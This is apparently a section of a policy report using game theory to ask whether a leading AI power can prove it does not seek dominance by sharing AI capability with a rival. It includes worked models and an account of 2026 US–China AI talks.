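# When sharing AI capability shows that a leading power does not seek dominance

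## How a costly act can show what a state wants

In international relations, reassurance means one state trying to convince another that it does not intend to attack or subdue it. States have tried this by cutting their armies, buying weapons that serve mainly for defence, and joining institutions that limit what they can do. A state far ahead in artificial intelligence (AI) could gain military and economic power that no other state can match, and the states behind it have to guess how it would use that power. One proposal is for the leading state to share some of its AI capability with the state it wants to reassure. Sharing would be good evidence of peaceful intentions only if a state with other intentions would refuse to share, and it is far from obvious that it would.

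In this section, the leader is the state ahead in AI and the rival is the state behind it. The leader may give AI capability to the rival, which receives it and judges the leader's intentions. The leader is either a security-seeker, which wants safety and would not use a decisive advantage to subdue the rival, or a dominance-seeker, which would. A decisive advantage (many writers say "decisive strategic advantage") is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. A capability transfer is any step that gives the rival access to AI models, their weights, the know-how for training them, or computing power. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's consent. Real governments contain factions and change hands, so they do not fit neatly into either type, but separating security-seekers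 from dominance-seekers makes it possible to ask what a given act would reveal.

The leader knows whether it is a security-seeker, but the rival does not. A rival that fears subjugation may turn to opposition even when it thinks subjugation unlikely. Opposition covers everything a distrustful state does to stop the leader, from arms racing and sabotage to preventive war. Suppose that opposition always works, and that the rival loses 1 unit by opposing the leader but would lose 20 if subjugated. Let t be the rival's prior trust, the probability it gives, before any signal, to the leader's being a security-seeker. Leaving the leader alone then carries an expected loss of 20(1 − t), which is more than 1 whenever t is below 0.95. Even a rival that was 90% sure the leader was a security-seeker would therefore oppose it. These figures are invented, and opposition does not always work, but in general,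 the worse the outcome a rival fears, the more trust it needs to leave the leader alone.

A security-seeker in this position faces opposition because of intentions it does not have, and if it arms itself in response, it looks more dangerous still. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes the security dilemma as a situation where states with benign intentions compete for power to make themselves safer and, in doing so, make others less safe. Scholars have long disagreed about how often states can escape it. Offensive realists, including John Mearsheimer, hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and must plan for the worst. Their critics reply that some acts are so unattractive to an aggressive state that only a peaceful one would choose them. Offensive realists answer that such acts face a "Goldilocks problem". When states are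 frightened, a gesture large enough to convince anyone is too dangerous for a peaceful state to make. If they are safe enough to risk the gesture, an aggressive state can risk it too, and will make it while waiting for a better moment to strike.

### Words, and costs that everyone pays alike

A rival learns nothing when a leader announces that it is a security-seeker, because a dominance-seeker would make the same announcement. It loses nothing by doing so and might avoid the rival's opposition. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which both kinds of leader act alike, so the act doesn't reveal which kind the leader is. In a separating equilibrium, the two kinds act differently, so the act reveals the kind. "Stable" means that neither kind of leader could do better by switching to the other's behaviour, given how the rival interprets each act, and that the rival's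 interpretation is correct.

Many signals fall between these extremes, and Bayes' rule measures how much they tell. Take a rival with prior trust of 0.25. If security-seekers make some gesture nine times in ten and dominance-seekers make it three times in ten, a rival that sees the gesture should raise its trust to

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 0.5.

If leaders who seek dominance make the gesture nine times in ten, just as other leaders do, the rival's trust stays at 0.25, however generous the gesture looks. The rival has to judge how much more often a leader who does not seek dominance would make the gesture than one who does, which is harder than judging whether the gesture was friendly.

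In 2013, Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay published a formal model that they claimed supports offensive realism. Yoder and Haynes point out that the only communication in the model is "cheap talk", meaning statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker. Its pessimistic result therefore applies to such statements and not to costly acts. Some declarations are costly too, because a government that commits to a peaceful ideology before its own public may suffer at home if it departs from it. Several scholars count such a commitment as a real signal. The signal depends on the public's readiness to punish the leader, so a rival has to judge whether the public could and would do so.

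An expensive act shows what a state wants only if a state seeking dominance would be less willing to take it than one seeking security. The leader could burn ten billion dollars in public as a token of good faith, but the money is worth as much to a dominance-seeker as to a security-seeker. If the rival's trust is worth more than ten billion to each of them, both will burn the money, and if it is worth less, neither will. The rival learns nothing about the leader's aims in either case. Michael Spence made the same point about the job market in 1973. An employer can infer ability from a degree because able students earn degrees with less effort. If everyone needed the same effort and the salary at the end were the same, employers could not infer ability from a degree.

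An equal cost can still separate two kinds of state if one of them values the prize more. In a crisis over territory, an expensive mobilisation can show resolve, because the state that cares more about the territory will spend more to keep it. This helps little when a state is trying to reassure a rival, and may even have the opposite effect. A dominance-seeker has strong reason to want the rival's trust, because it hopes to rise without opposition, and it may well be willing to give up more for that trust than a security-seeker would.

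An act is therefore reassuring only if a state seeking dominance would lose more by it than a state seeking security. Giving up the means of conquest seems to fit, because a state with no wish to conquer loses little that it wants. Yoder and Haynes list examples such as cutting military investment, passing up easy opportunities to expand, and investing in mainly defensive technologies. But restraint also exposes the security-seeker to attack, so it loses something too. Whether the act reassures then depends on how each state's loss compares with what it would gain from being trusted.

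### Kydd's two-round game

The political scientist Andrew Kydd set out the standard model in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), where he also discussed Mikhail Gorbachev's reassurance of the West. He returned to the model in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Yoder and Haynes, who later tested the model as a game with laboratory subjects, give a version with simple numbers.

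Two states face each other. Each is either benign or hostile, and each knows its own kind but not the other's. Each believes with probability t that the other is benign. "Benign" corresponds to security-seeker and "hostile" to dominance-seeker, although in Kydd's game the doubt runs in both directions and neither state need be ahead. Both states choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. These are the payoffs to a state of each kind:

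| Own move | Other state's move | Payoff if benign | Payoff if hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | −1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 |

A benign state has the preferences of a player in a stag hunt, a game named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together and leave to hunt hares only when they doubt that the others will stay at their posts. Such a state likes joint cooperation best and defects out of fear. A hostile state has the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. It does better by defecting whatever the other state does, and does best when it defects while the other cooperates. The two kinds of state have different payoffs only when the other state cooperates. Both receive −1 if they cooperate and the other state defects.

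The states play two rounds. A factor a scales every payoff in the first round, so a = 0.5 means that the first round has half the stakes of the second. After the first round, each state sees what the other did and revises its trust. They then play the second round at full stakes.

In the second round, a hostile state always defects because no further rounds follow. A benign state's choice depends on its revised trust, written t′. If it cooperates, it earns 2 with probability t′ and loses 1 otherwise, for an average of 3t′ − 1. If it defects, it earns 1 with probability t′ and nothing otherwise, for an average of t′. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when 3t′ − 1 ≥ t′, which means t′ must be at least one half.

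So two benign states with prior trust below one half will defect on each other in the main round if they learned nothing in the opening one. Each would have preferred to cooperate, but misses the payoff of 2 because it could not tell whether the other was benign, which an informative opening round would have shown.

### The stakes that separate the two kinds

If benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile states defect, and everyone knows this, then everyone will take cooperation as proof of benign intentions and defection as proof of hostile ones. This is a separating equilibrium if neither kind of state would gain by behaving like the other, and the payoff table is enough to check that.

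With these numbers, benign and hostile states gain the same amount in the second round from having cooperated in the first. A benign state that cooperates meets another benign state with probability t. They recognise each other, cooperate at full stakes and earn 2 each. Against a hostile state, a benign state earns nothing in the second round, so its expected gain is 2t. A hostile state that imitates a benign one also meets a benign state with probability t. The benign state now trusts it, and the hostile state earns 2 by defecting, so its expected gain is also 2t.

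A hostile state loses more on average than a benign one by cooperating in the first round. If the other state is benign, a hostile state that cooperates earns 1 instead of 2. If the other state is hostile, it earns −1 instead of 0. It gives up 1 in both cases, so its loss is a when the stakes are scaled by a. A benign state that cooperates also gives up 1 against a hostile state, but it gains 1 against another benign state because it prefers joint cooperation to exploiting a partner. If t is the probability that the other state is benign, the benign state's average loss is a[(1 − t) − t], or a(1 − 2t).

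The two kinds separate when the prize is worth the price to a benign state and not worth it to a hostile one:

a(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t ≤ a.

For prior trust below one half, this puts a between two limits:

2t ≤ a ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

With t = 0.25, the limits on the size of the opening step, a, are 0.5 and 1. At a = 0.75, a benign state expects 0.31 over both rounds from cooperating first and 0.19 from defecting, so it cooperates. A hostile state expects 0.13 from cooperating and 0.38 from defecting, so it defects. If the step were only a = 0.3 and the other side still took cooperation as proof that a state is benign, a hostile state would expect 0.35 from cooperating and 0.15 from defecting. It would therefore cooperate too, and cooperation would no longer prove anything. At a = 1.5, even a benign state expects less from cooperating (0.13) than from defecting (0.38), so neither type of state sends the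 signal.

The lower limit keeps the gesture credible by making the opening step matter enough that a hostile state would rather take its gains at once than wait for larger ones. The upper limit keeps the gesture small enough for a frightened but peaceful state to risk. Kydd's answer to the Goldilocks problem is a gesture between these limits. There is always room between them, because dividing 2t by a number smaller than 1 gives something larger than 2t. Yoder and Haynes quote his conclusion that benign states can come to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

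The algebra also shows how thin the range becomes:

| Prior trust t | Smallest a that separates | Largest a that separates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0204 |

When trust (t) is 0.25, the largest workable step is twice the smallest. It is a quarter larger than the smallest at t = 0.1 and only about 2 per cent larger at t = 0.01. When t is below 0.25, the largest workable step is also less than 1, so the opening step has to be smaller than what comes after it. Two very distrustful states can therefore reassure each other only if they can start with something modest, because neither would dare to stake everything at once.

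Yoder and Haynes name the equilibria that occur outside this range. When trust is below one half and the stakes are above the upper limit, there is a competitive pooling equilibrium, in which both kinds defect in both rounds. This is the world that offensive realists describe. When trust is below one half and the stakes are under the lower limit, there is a mixed-strategy equilibrium. Hostile states sometimes imitate benign ones, benign states sometimes respond with cooperation, and a friendly opening is weak evidence. When trust is one half or more and the stakes are below 2t, there is a cooperative pooling equilibrium. Everyone cooperates in the first round, so nobody learns anything from it. Benign states cooperate again in the second round because of their initial trust, and hostile states exploit them. At that level of trust, stakes of 2t or more separate the kinds, and there is no upper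 limit because benign states are already willing to take the risk.

There is also an equilibrium, at every level of trust and stakes, in which all states defect in both rounds because they expect each other to. Kydd sets it aside, as do Yoder and Haynes, reasoning that states with enough trust in each other would be unlikely to settle on defection when both would do better by cooperating. That seems fair for trusting states. The equilibrium is harder to dismiss for states that start out deeply suspicious, because a rival certain that every gift is a trick would have no reason to respond to one, and a leader that knew this would have no reason to offer one.

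### What the result depends on

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd states the general condition that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In the worked version, the benign state's sacrifice, a(1 − 2t), is smaller than the hostile state's, a, and everything else follows from that difference. The sacrifices differ because only a hostile state has gains from exploitation to give up when it cooperates.

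The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that exploitation harms benign and hostile states equally. Yoder and Haynes present this as its premise: both kinds of state value their own security, so cooperating is equally dangerous for each. That is plausible, but the result is sensitive to it. Suppose exploitation does h units of harm to a hostile state and 1 unit to a benign state. The hostile state's loss from cooperating becomes a multiplied by t + (1 − t)h, and the two kinds can separate only if h is at least (1 − 3t)/(1 − t). At t = 0.25, h need only reach one third, but at t = 0.1 it must reach about 0.78. A hostile state that suffered three quarters as much as a benign one would then always find imitation worthwhile, and no size of opening step would expose it. Kydd's conclusion that reassurance is available at any level of distrust holds when the two kinds are equally vulnerable,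 or nearly so. If hostile states are less vulnerable than that, the most distrustful pairs can no longer reassure each other.

The model also assumes that both governments know more than they are likely to. They know t and can set a to any value. The range runs from 0.3 to 0.43 at a trust of 0.15 and from 0.2 to 0.25 at a trust of 0.1, so the two ranges do not overlap. A government that misjudged trust by five percentage points could choose an opening step that looked well measured and still failed. It might correct the error over several steps, and Kydd does describe reassurance as a process in which small steps earn enough trust for larger ones. But each step still has to tempt a hostile state, or it will not change what the other side already believes.

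A rival can also learn from a refusal. Inside the separating range, every benign state makes the gesture, so a state that declines must be hostile. Above the range, benign states decline too, so a rival learns nothing from a refusal. When a leader keeps its technology, a rival can therefore draw a conclusion only if it knows how dangerous the transfer would have looked to a security-seeker. People arguing about intentions tend to skip this step and treat every refusal as proof of hostility, or every refusal as prudence.

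Kydd's game differs from the case of AI in two important ways. In the game, both states move at once and each has to reassure the other, whereas a leader in AI makes the transfer alone and the rival then decides how to respond. The game's first round also changes only what the states believe going into the second. A capability transfer would change the balance of power too, because the rival could keep using what it received. Yoder and Haynes note that shifting power adds obstacles to credible signaling, but that reassurance is still feasible in theory in recent models, including some of their own. Feasibility means that some suitable act exists, and whether giving away AI is one depends on how much a leader that seeks dominance would lose by it, compared with one that does not.

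### Where governments stand

No government has publicly offered a rival frontier AI as reassurance, so far as official statements and press reports show. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," President Trump told reporters after his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The refusal is weak evidence about American intentions, since a security-seeker might also refuse a transfer that it thought too dangerous. The two governments did agree to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It first met that month and was due to meet again by the end of November, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's account, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). They also agreed on a channel for communicating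 about AI incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent spoke of an agreement that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included it. None of this gives China any AI capability, and on 16 November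 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington still licenses sales of some less advanced chips, but Trump defended those sales by arguing that China would otherwise make its own, not as a way to reassure it. The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and neither government appears to have published a result.

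## The condition a transfer of AI capability must meet

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the theory of costly signals to a country on course for a decisive advantage in AI. They have the United States in mind. A rival that expects to end up at that country's mercy might start a preventive war, fighting now because it fears being too weak later. Patell and Guest look for acts that would persuade the rival not to. They assume only that a rival may fear a decisive advantage, not that AI will give anyone one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe what a rival might fear. AI might find the submarines and mobile launchers that carry its nuclear weapons, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through, and the rival could then no longer deter an attack. Some analysts doubt this, because they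 expect countermeasures to defeat such methods or spies to erase any lead. But Rendall and colleagues add that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Governments sink costs by spending money or effort at once, as when they mobilise troops. They tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, usually through punishment by their own voters. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies costs by when they are incurred and whether the sender's later conduct changes them. This gives four kinds of cost, two of which previously had no name. Instalment costs are incurred in the future whatever the sender does, while reducible costs are incurred at once but can be recovered if the sender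 keeps its word. When the United States builds a nuclear base in another country to show that it will defend that country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because a government that goes on to fight recovers part of the expense through smaller losses.

In December 2017, Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. They read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 out of 10, and judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. A high cost made the threat more believable for every kind of cost, but a low cost helped only if it was reducible. These results concern threats, so Patell and Guest had to reverse the signals to fit reassurance. A state that builds shelters recovers its costs by fighting, whereas a state that wants to reassure has to recover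 its costs by not fighting.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Does attacking the rival change the bill? | Can it separate the two kinds of leader, according to Patell and Guest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Never |
| Instalment | Later | No | Never |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the leader pays only if it attacks | Only if a dominance-seeker prefers war to leaving its advantage unused |
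| Reducible | At once | Yes, the leader recovers the cost if it holds back | Only under the same condition |

All four results come from the same game with different payoffs. At the start, the leader knows whether it is a security-seeker or a dominance-seeker, while the rival has only its prior trust. The leader chooses a signal of size m, which may be zero. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does, each side loses c and the game ends. Otherwise, the leader obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it against the rival. Using it is worth V to a dominance-seeker and nothing to a security-seeker, and leaves the rival worse off than war would have. If the leader holds back, both sides get zero, apart from any loss the leader has yet to bear from its signal.

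### Why a dominance-seeker will match any sunk cost

Suppose that the war would cost the leader 10 and that dominance is worth 100 to a dominance-seeker. A security-seeker will accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. A dominance-seeker that accepts the sunk cost avoids the war and also gains 100, so it comes out ahead at any sunk cost below 110. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a security-seeker would. In general, if the war costs c and dominance is worth V, a security-seeker's limit is c and a dominance-seeker's is V + c, which is larger whenever V is positive.

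Instalment costs fail for the same reason. The leader incurs them whether or not it attacks, so they don't make attacking less attractive once it has the advantage.

This is consistent with Kydd's game. In that game, an opening gesture of the right size can expose a hostile state at any level of trust, because a hostile state has to give up an early gain to look benign. In Patell and Guest's game, the leader has nothing to seize until the decisive advantage arrives, so a dominance-seeker loses nothing by waiting.

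### Promises with penalties

Tying hands can change the leader's final decision, because the leader incurs the penalty m only if it attacks. If m is at least as large as the prize V, neither kind of leader gains by attacking. Both make the promise and keep it. Patell and Guest prove that this pooling equilibrium exists exactly when m ≥ V. The rival learns nothing about the leader's intentions from the promise, but it can leave the leader alone because even a dominance-seeker would gain nothing by breaking the promise.

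A promise of this sort does not distinguish a security-seeker from a dominance-seeker, however large the penalty for breaking it. A security-seeker will make the promise because it never expects to incur the penalty. A dominance-seeker will make it too, because at worst it will keep its word and get zero, which is still better than losing 10 in a war.

Patell and Guest found one exception. A dominance-seeker may dread leaving its advantage unused, because the rival might then build powerful AI of its own. They count this dread as a loss of r. If r is at least as large as c, the loss from war, a dominance-seeker would rather have the war now than promise restraint and wait. Suppose the loss from war is 10, the loss from dread is 15 and the penalty for breaking the promise is 120. A dominance-seeker that had promised restraint would get −20 by attacking (100 − 120) and −15 by holding back.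 Both are worse than the −10 it would get from war now, so it refuses to promise, which reveals that it seeks dominance.

The general conditions, r ≥ c and m ≥ V + c, are hard to meet. The signal works only if a dominance-seeker would prefer a war, possibly against a nuclear power, to a future in which the rival might catch up. A security-seeker may also worry about the rival catching up, but that worry must be smaller than the cost of the war.

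Reducible costs lead to the same conditions. The leader hands over something valuable and gets it back only if it shows restraint, for example by putting computing power in escrow with a third party. Unlike the penalty for breaking a promise, this penalty does not depend on anyone's indignation. Voters may not want to punish a leader for breaking its word to an adversary, especially if their country gained from it. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all, although Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment that found reputation could make assurances credible. Other countries normally punish a state through their later dealings with it, and a state with a decisive advantage might not need those dealings.

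The size of the penalty is a problem for both kinds of signal, because it has to match the value of dominating every rival, and a sum that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Patell and Guest still think restraint is worth trying, because a real rival would have doubts that their games leave out. It might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that the United States would use one. A modest rise in trust could then be enough to prevent war.

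### What a transfer takes away

Giving a rival AI models, or the know-how to train them, makes that rival harder to dominate, which burning money does not. That loss matters far more to a leader that seeks dominance than to one that does not. Slantchev (2005) made a related argument in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, that mobilising troops is more than a sunk cost because it also raises a state's chance of winning a war. A transfer also changes the odds, but against the state that makes it.

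Patell and Guest define restraint as declining to use an advantage, so they do not cover steps that keep AI capability evenly balanced. This report's model, set out below, has the same two kinds of leader, but in it the leader's act can change its chance of dominance, and opposition might fail.

The leader either makes a transfer or refuses. The rival sees which it did, and then opposes the leader or stands aside. If the leader keeps everything and the rival stands aside, the leader has a 0.6 chance of dominance, meaning the chance that it will gain a decisive advantage that it could use against the rival. Opposition halves that chance. The other quantities are these:

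| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Leader's chance of dominance if it makes the transfer and the rival stands aside | 0.2 |
| q | Leader's chance of dominance if it refuses and the rival opposes it | 0.3 |
| c | Cost of opposition to the leader | 10 |
| k | Cost of the transfer to either kind of leader, apart from the lost chance of dominance; at most c | 4 |
| V | Value of dominance to the leader | 100 for a dominance-seeker, 0 for a security-seeker |

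If a transfer leads the rival to stand aside and a refusal leads it to oppose, a leader expects pV − k from the transfer and qV − c from refusing. It makes the transfer when

pV − k ≥ qV − c, or (q − p)V ≤ c − k.

If p is smaller than q, dividing both sides by q − p gives

V ≤ (c − k)/(q − p).

The right-hand side is a cutoff. A leader makes the transfer if it values dominance less than this and refuses if it values dominance more. The transfer therefore separates security-seekers from dominance-seekers only if p is below q and the cutoff lies between the values that the two put on dominance. If p is at least q, every leader would rather make the transfer, because it would avoid the losses from opposition and have at least as good a chance of dominance.

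In the example, the cutoff is (10 − 4)/(0.3 − 0.2) = 60. A security-seeker is below it and a dominance-seeker is above it:

| Leader | Makes the transfer, rival stands aside | Refuses, rival opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Security-seeker (V = 0) | −4 | −10 |
| Dominance-seeker (V = 100) | 0.2 × 100 − 4 = 16 | 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 |

A security-seeker is better off by 6 if it makes the transfer. A dominance-seeker that imitated it would also avoid opposition, for the same net gain of 6, but would give up a one-in-ten chance at dominance, which it values at 10. It therefore refuses the transfer and risks the rival's opposition.

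Yoder describes the same pattern in earlier models of reassurance, where the "greediest" states pursue their aims at once and accept opposition instead of hiding what they want. Less greedy states still hide their aims. For example, a leader that valued dominance at 50 would expect 6 from the transfer and 5 from refusing, so it would make the transfer and look like a security-seeker.

The model compares a transfer with the position the leader would be in if it refused, although the more natural comparison is with its present position. If a transfer cut the leader's chance of dominance from 0.6 to 0.35, it would look generous. But if refusing led to opposition that cut the chance to 0.3, a dominance-seeker would prefer the transfer, with an expected payoff of 31 rather than 20. It would get peace in return for giving up something it expected to lose anyway.

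The rival must also have reason to respond as the leader expects. Suppose that the rival would lose 100 if dominated and 3 by opposing the leader, and that its prior trust is 0.5. These values support a separating equilibrium, in which only a dominance-seeker refuses and only a security-seeker makes the transfer. After a refusal, the rival expects to lose 60 by standing aside and 33 by opposing (3 + 0.3 × 100), so it opposes. After a transfer, it loses nothing by standing aside and 3 by opposing, so it stands aside.

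Without a signal, the rival would expect to lose 30 by standing aside and 18 by opposing. It would therefore oppose a security-seeker as well as a dominance-seeker, so the security-seeker is willing to give up 4 to show which it is.

### When opposition always succeeds

Patell and Guest's impossibility result reappears if q is zero. In their game, a preventive war permanently ends the leader's bid for dominance, so a dominance-seeker that refuses to signal gets −10 and has no chance of winning. If it makes the transfer, it keeps some chance, p. Even if p were only 0.01, its expected payoff from the transfer would be −3 (0.01 × 100 − 4), which is better than −10. Since p cannot be negative, no transfer that a security-seeker was willing to make could deter a dominance-seeker.

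A pure sunk cost fails to separate the two kinds of leader even when opposition is unreliable, because it leaves the leader's chance of dominance at 0.6, twice what opposition would leave. A dominance-seeker that gave up 10, the most a security-seeker might give up, would still expect 50, against 20 from refusing. A transfer can expose a dominance-seeker only if it would reduce the leader's chance of dominance by more than opposition would, and if opposition would leave the leader some chance to protect. In the example, that remaining chance, q, must be at least 0.06 for a transfer costing 4 to separate the two kinds, even if the transfer reduced the chance of dominance to zero.

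A transfer is therefore informative only if the rival's opposition might fail. A leading power that seeks dominance will refuse to share, and so reveal its aim, only if it thinks it could win a contest. If it is sure the rival can stop it, it has every reason to share. This is a problem for the rival, which wants its opposition to be as effective as possible.

The rival also learns nothing about the leader's aims if its opposition would be too weak. If opposing lowered the leader's chance only from 0.6 to 0.58, the rival would lose 3 to avoid an expected loss of 2, so it would stand aside even if it knew the leader sought dominance. The leader would then have no opposition to avert and no reason to give anything away. Yoder's general condition is that states have reason to reassure only when the receiver can make itself safer by making the sender worse off.

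The exception Patell and Guest found for tying hands also depends on a dominance-seeker that would rather be opposed than trusted. To produce that preference, they had to assume it has a special dread of an unused advantage. When opposition can fail, the preference can arise without that dread, because the dominance-seeker may still get what it wants even when opposed.

### Revealing intentions and removing capacity

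A transfer may calm the rival by showing what the leader wants. A large enough transfer may also calm the rival by leaving the leader unable to do much harm, in which case the leader's intentions hardly matter. To separate these effects, suppose that opposition would halve the leader's remaining chance of dominance after a transfer and would still lower the rival's payoff by 3.

At p = 0.2, opposition after the transfer would lower the leader's chance to 0.1. That would save the rival 10 if the leader were a dominance-seeker. If the rival had learned nothing from the transfer, its trust would still be 0.5, and opposition would save it 5 on average. Since 5 is more than 3, it would then oppose the leader despite the gift, so this transfer keeps the peace only because the rival learns about the leader's aims from it.

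At p = 0.06, opposition would save the rival at most 3 even if it were certain that the leader sought dominance, so it can stand aside without judging the leader's aims. The table shows how this changes with the size of the transfer, with k held at 4 for simplicity.

| Leader's chance of dominance after the transfer (p) | What a dominance-seeker expects from imitating (refusing brings 20) | Must the rival learn something before it will stand aside? |
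|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 31 | Yes |
| 0.27 | 23 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 16 | Yes |
| 0.12 | 8 | Not if its trust is already 0.5 |
| 0.06 | 2 | No, whatever its trust |

When the rival's prior trust in the leader is 0.5, a transfer reassures the rival by revealing the leader's intentions if it leaves the leader with a chance of dominance between 0.12 and 0.24. Below 0.12, the rival could stand aside even if it had learned nothing about those intentions. Above 0.24, a leader that seeks dominance gains by making the same transfer, so the transfer doesn't reveal what the leader intends.

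Transfers just above that limit can still carry some information. At p = 0.27, there is an equilibrium in which every security-seeker makes the transfer and a dominance-seeker makes it two times in seven. Seeing the transfer raises a rival's trust from 0.5 to 0.78, so it is evidence of good intentions but not proof. The rival still opposes about one transfer in eight, which is just often enough to keep a dominance-seeker from making the transfer every time.

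Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an act that would make domination impossible, or nearly so. In their examples, the leader's own AI either lacks the abilities needed for domination or refuses to use them. Both would be hard to guarantee. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and users often find ways around the refusals. A system that cannot design weapons might still contribute to science that others turn into weapons, and a system that helps to build its successor might build one without these limits. A transfer avoids these technical problems because it works by strengthening the rival, not by controlling how the leader's AI behaves.

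A transfer does not avoid the problem of proof. Patell and Guest say that a foreclosure guarantee works only if a rival believes that the systems it knows about are limited and that no powerful systems are hidden from it. Hidden systems would undermine a transfer too. Suppose the rival thought a transfer had lowered the leader's chance of dominance to 0.2, but the leader had secretly kept a much stronger model and its real chance was 0.5. A dominance-seeker would expect 46 from that transfer and would readily make it. The condition depends on the leader's real chance after the transfer, so the rival needs some idea of what the leader has kept.

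Honest governments could also disagree about the numbers. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two states may judge the balance of power differently. A dominance-seeker uses its own estimates of p and q to decide whether to imitate a security-seeker. If it thought the transfer in the example would leave it with a chance of 0.25, it would expect 21 from imitating and would make the transfer. A rival that put the chance at 0.2, only five percentage points lower, would then mistake it for a security-seeker.

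### What an honest leader has to risk

In the example, a security-seeker loses much less from the transfer than it would from opposition. Yoder, who also worked on the laboratory test of Kydd's game, gives reasons to expect a larger loss from the transfer. Most of the reassuring acts that scholars have proposed leave even honest senders vulnerable, both to the state they want to reassure and to third parties. Arms control and trade deals, for example, are convincing only if they favour the receiver, because a hostile sender would also accept a deal that favoured itself. But a deal that favours the receiver leaves an honest sender vulnerable.

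Yoder contrasts reassurance with threats. A government that really will fight loses nothing by publicly promising to stand firm, since it never has to back down. An honest sender can give few signals of reassurance without losing something. Even a public commitment to a peaceful ideology would restrict how a leader could deal with other states that might be dangerous.

The argument applies fairly strongly to AI. A rival that received advanced models could use them for weapons or cyber-attacks against the leader, or pass them on to a third state. These risks are all part of k. A high k strengthens the signal by making imitation less attractive to a dominance-seeker. But once k exceeds c, a security-seeker with no interest in dominance would rather accept opposition than make the transfer. One that placed even a little value on dominance would refuse at a lower k, because the cutoff (c − k)/(q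 − p) falls towards zero as k approaches c.

The cost probably also rises with the size of the transfer. In the example, the leader lowers its chance of dominance from 0.6 to 0.2 at a cost of 4, which is 1 for each tenth that it gives up. Suppose that the cost always rises in proportion to the chance given up, but that the price per tenth can vary:

| Cost to the leader of each tenth of its chance given up | Values of p that separate the two kinds |
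|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.24 |
| 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.28 |
| 4 | None |

At a price of 2.5, a transfer must leave the leader with a chance between 0.2 and 0.28. Above 0.28, a dominance-seeker could copy the transfer, and below 0.2, a security-seeker would lose more from it than from opposition. At a price of 4, no transfer can distinguish the two. The leader would have to bring its chance below 0.3 to expose a dominance-seeker, but even reaching 0.3 would mean a loss of 12. A security-seeker would therefore keep its technology and accept the loss of 10 from opposition. The rival could not tell it from a dominance-seeker, so both would face opposition.

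To be informative, a transfer must reduce the leader's chance of dominance by at least as much as opposition would, which is 0.3 in the example. It must also make a security-seeker lose no more than the 10 it would lose from opposition. No transfer can meet both conditions if a security-seeker loses more than about 3.3 for each 0.1 reduction in that chance. This limit does not depend on how much a dominance-seeker wants dominance. The two conditions are a new form of the Goldilocks problem, but unlike in Kydd's game, there may be no gesture of the right size.

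A transfer that requires a large sacrifice can even appeal to a dominance-seeker but not to a security-seeker. Suppose that a transfer reduces the leader's payoff by 12 and that the rival would stand aside in return. The leader would then have a 0.4 chance of dominance, compared with 0.3 if it refused and the rival opposed it. A dominance-seeker expects 28 from the transfer and 20 from refusing, so it is willing to make the transfer. A security-seeker would lose 12 by the transfer and only 10 by refusing, so it keeps its technology. A rival that understood these payoffs would take the offer as evidence that the leader seeks dominance.

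## How large the lead is

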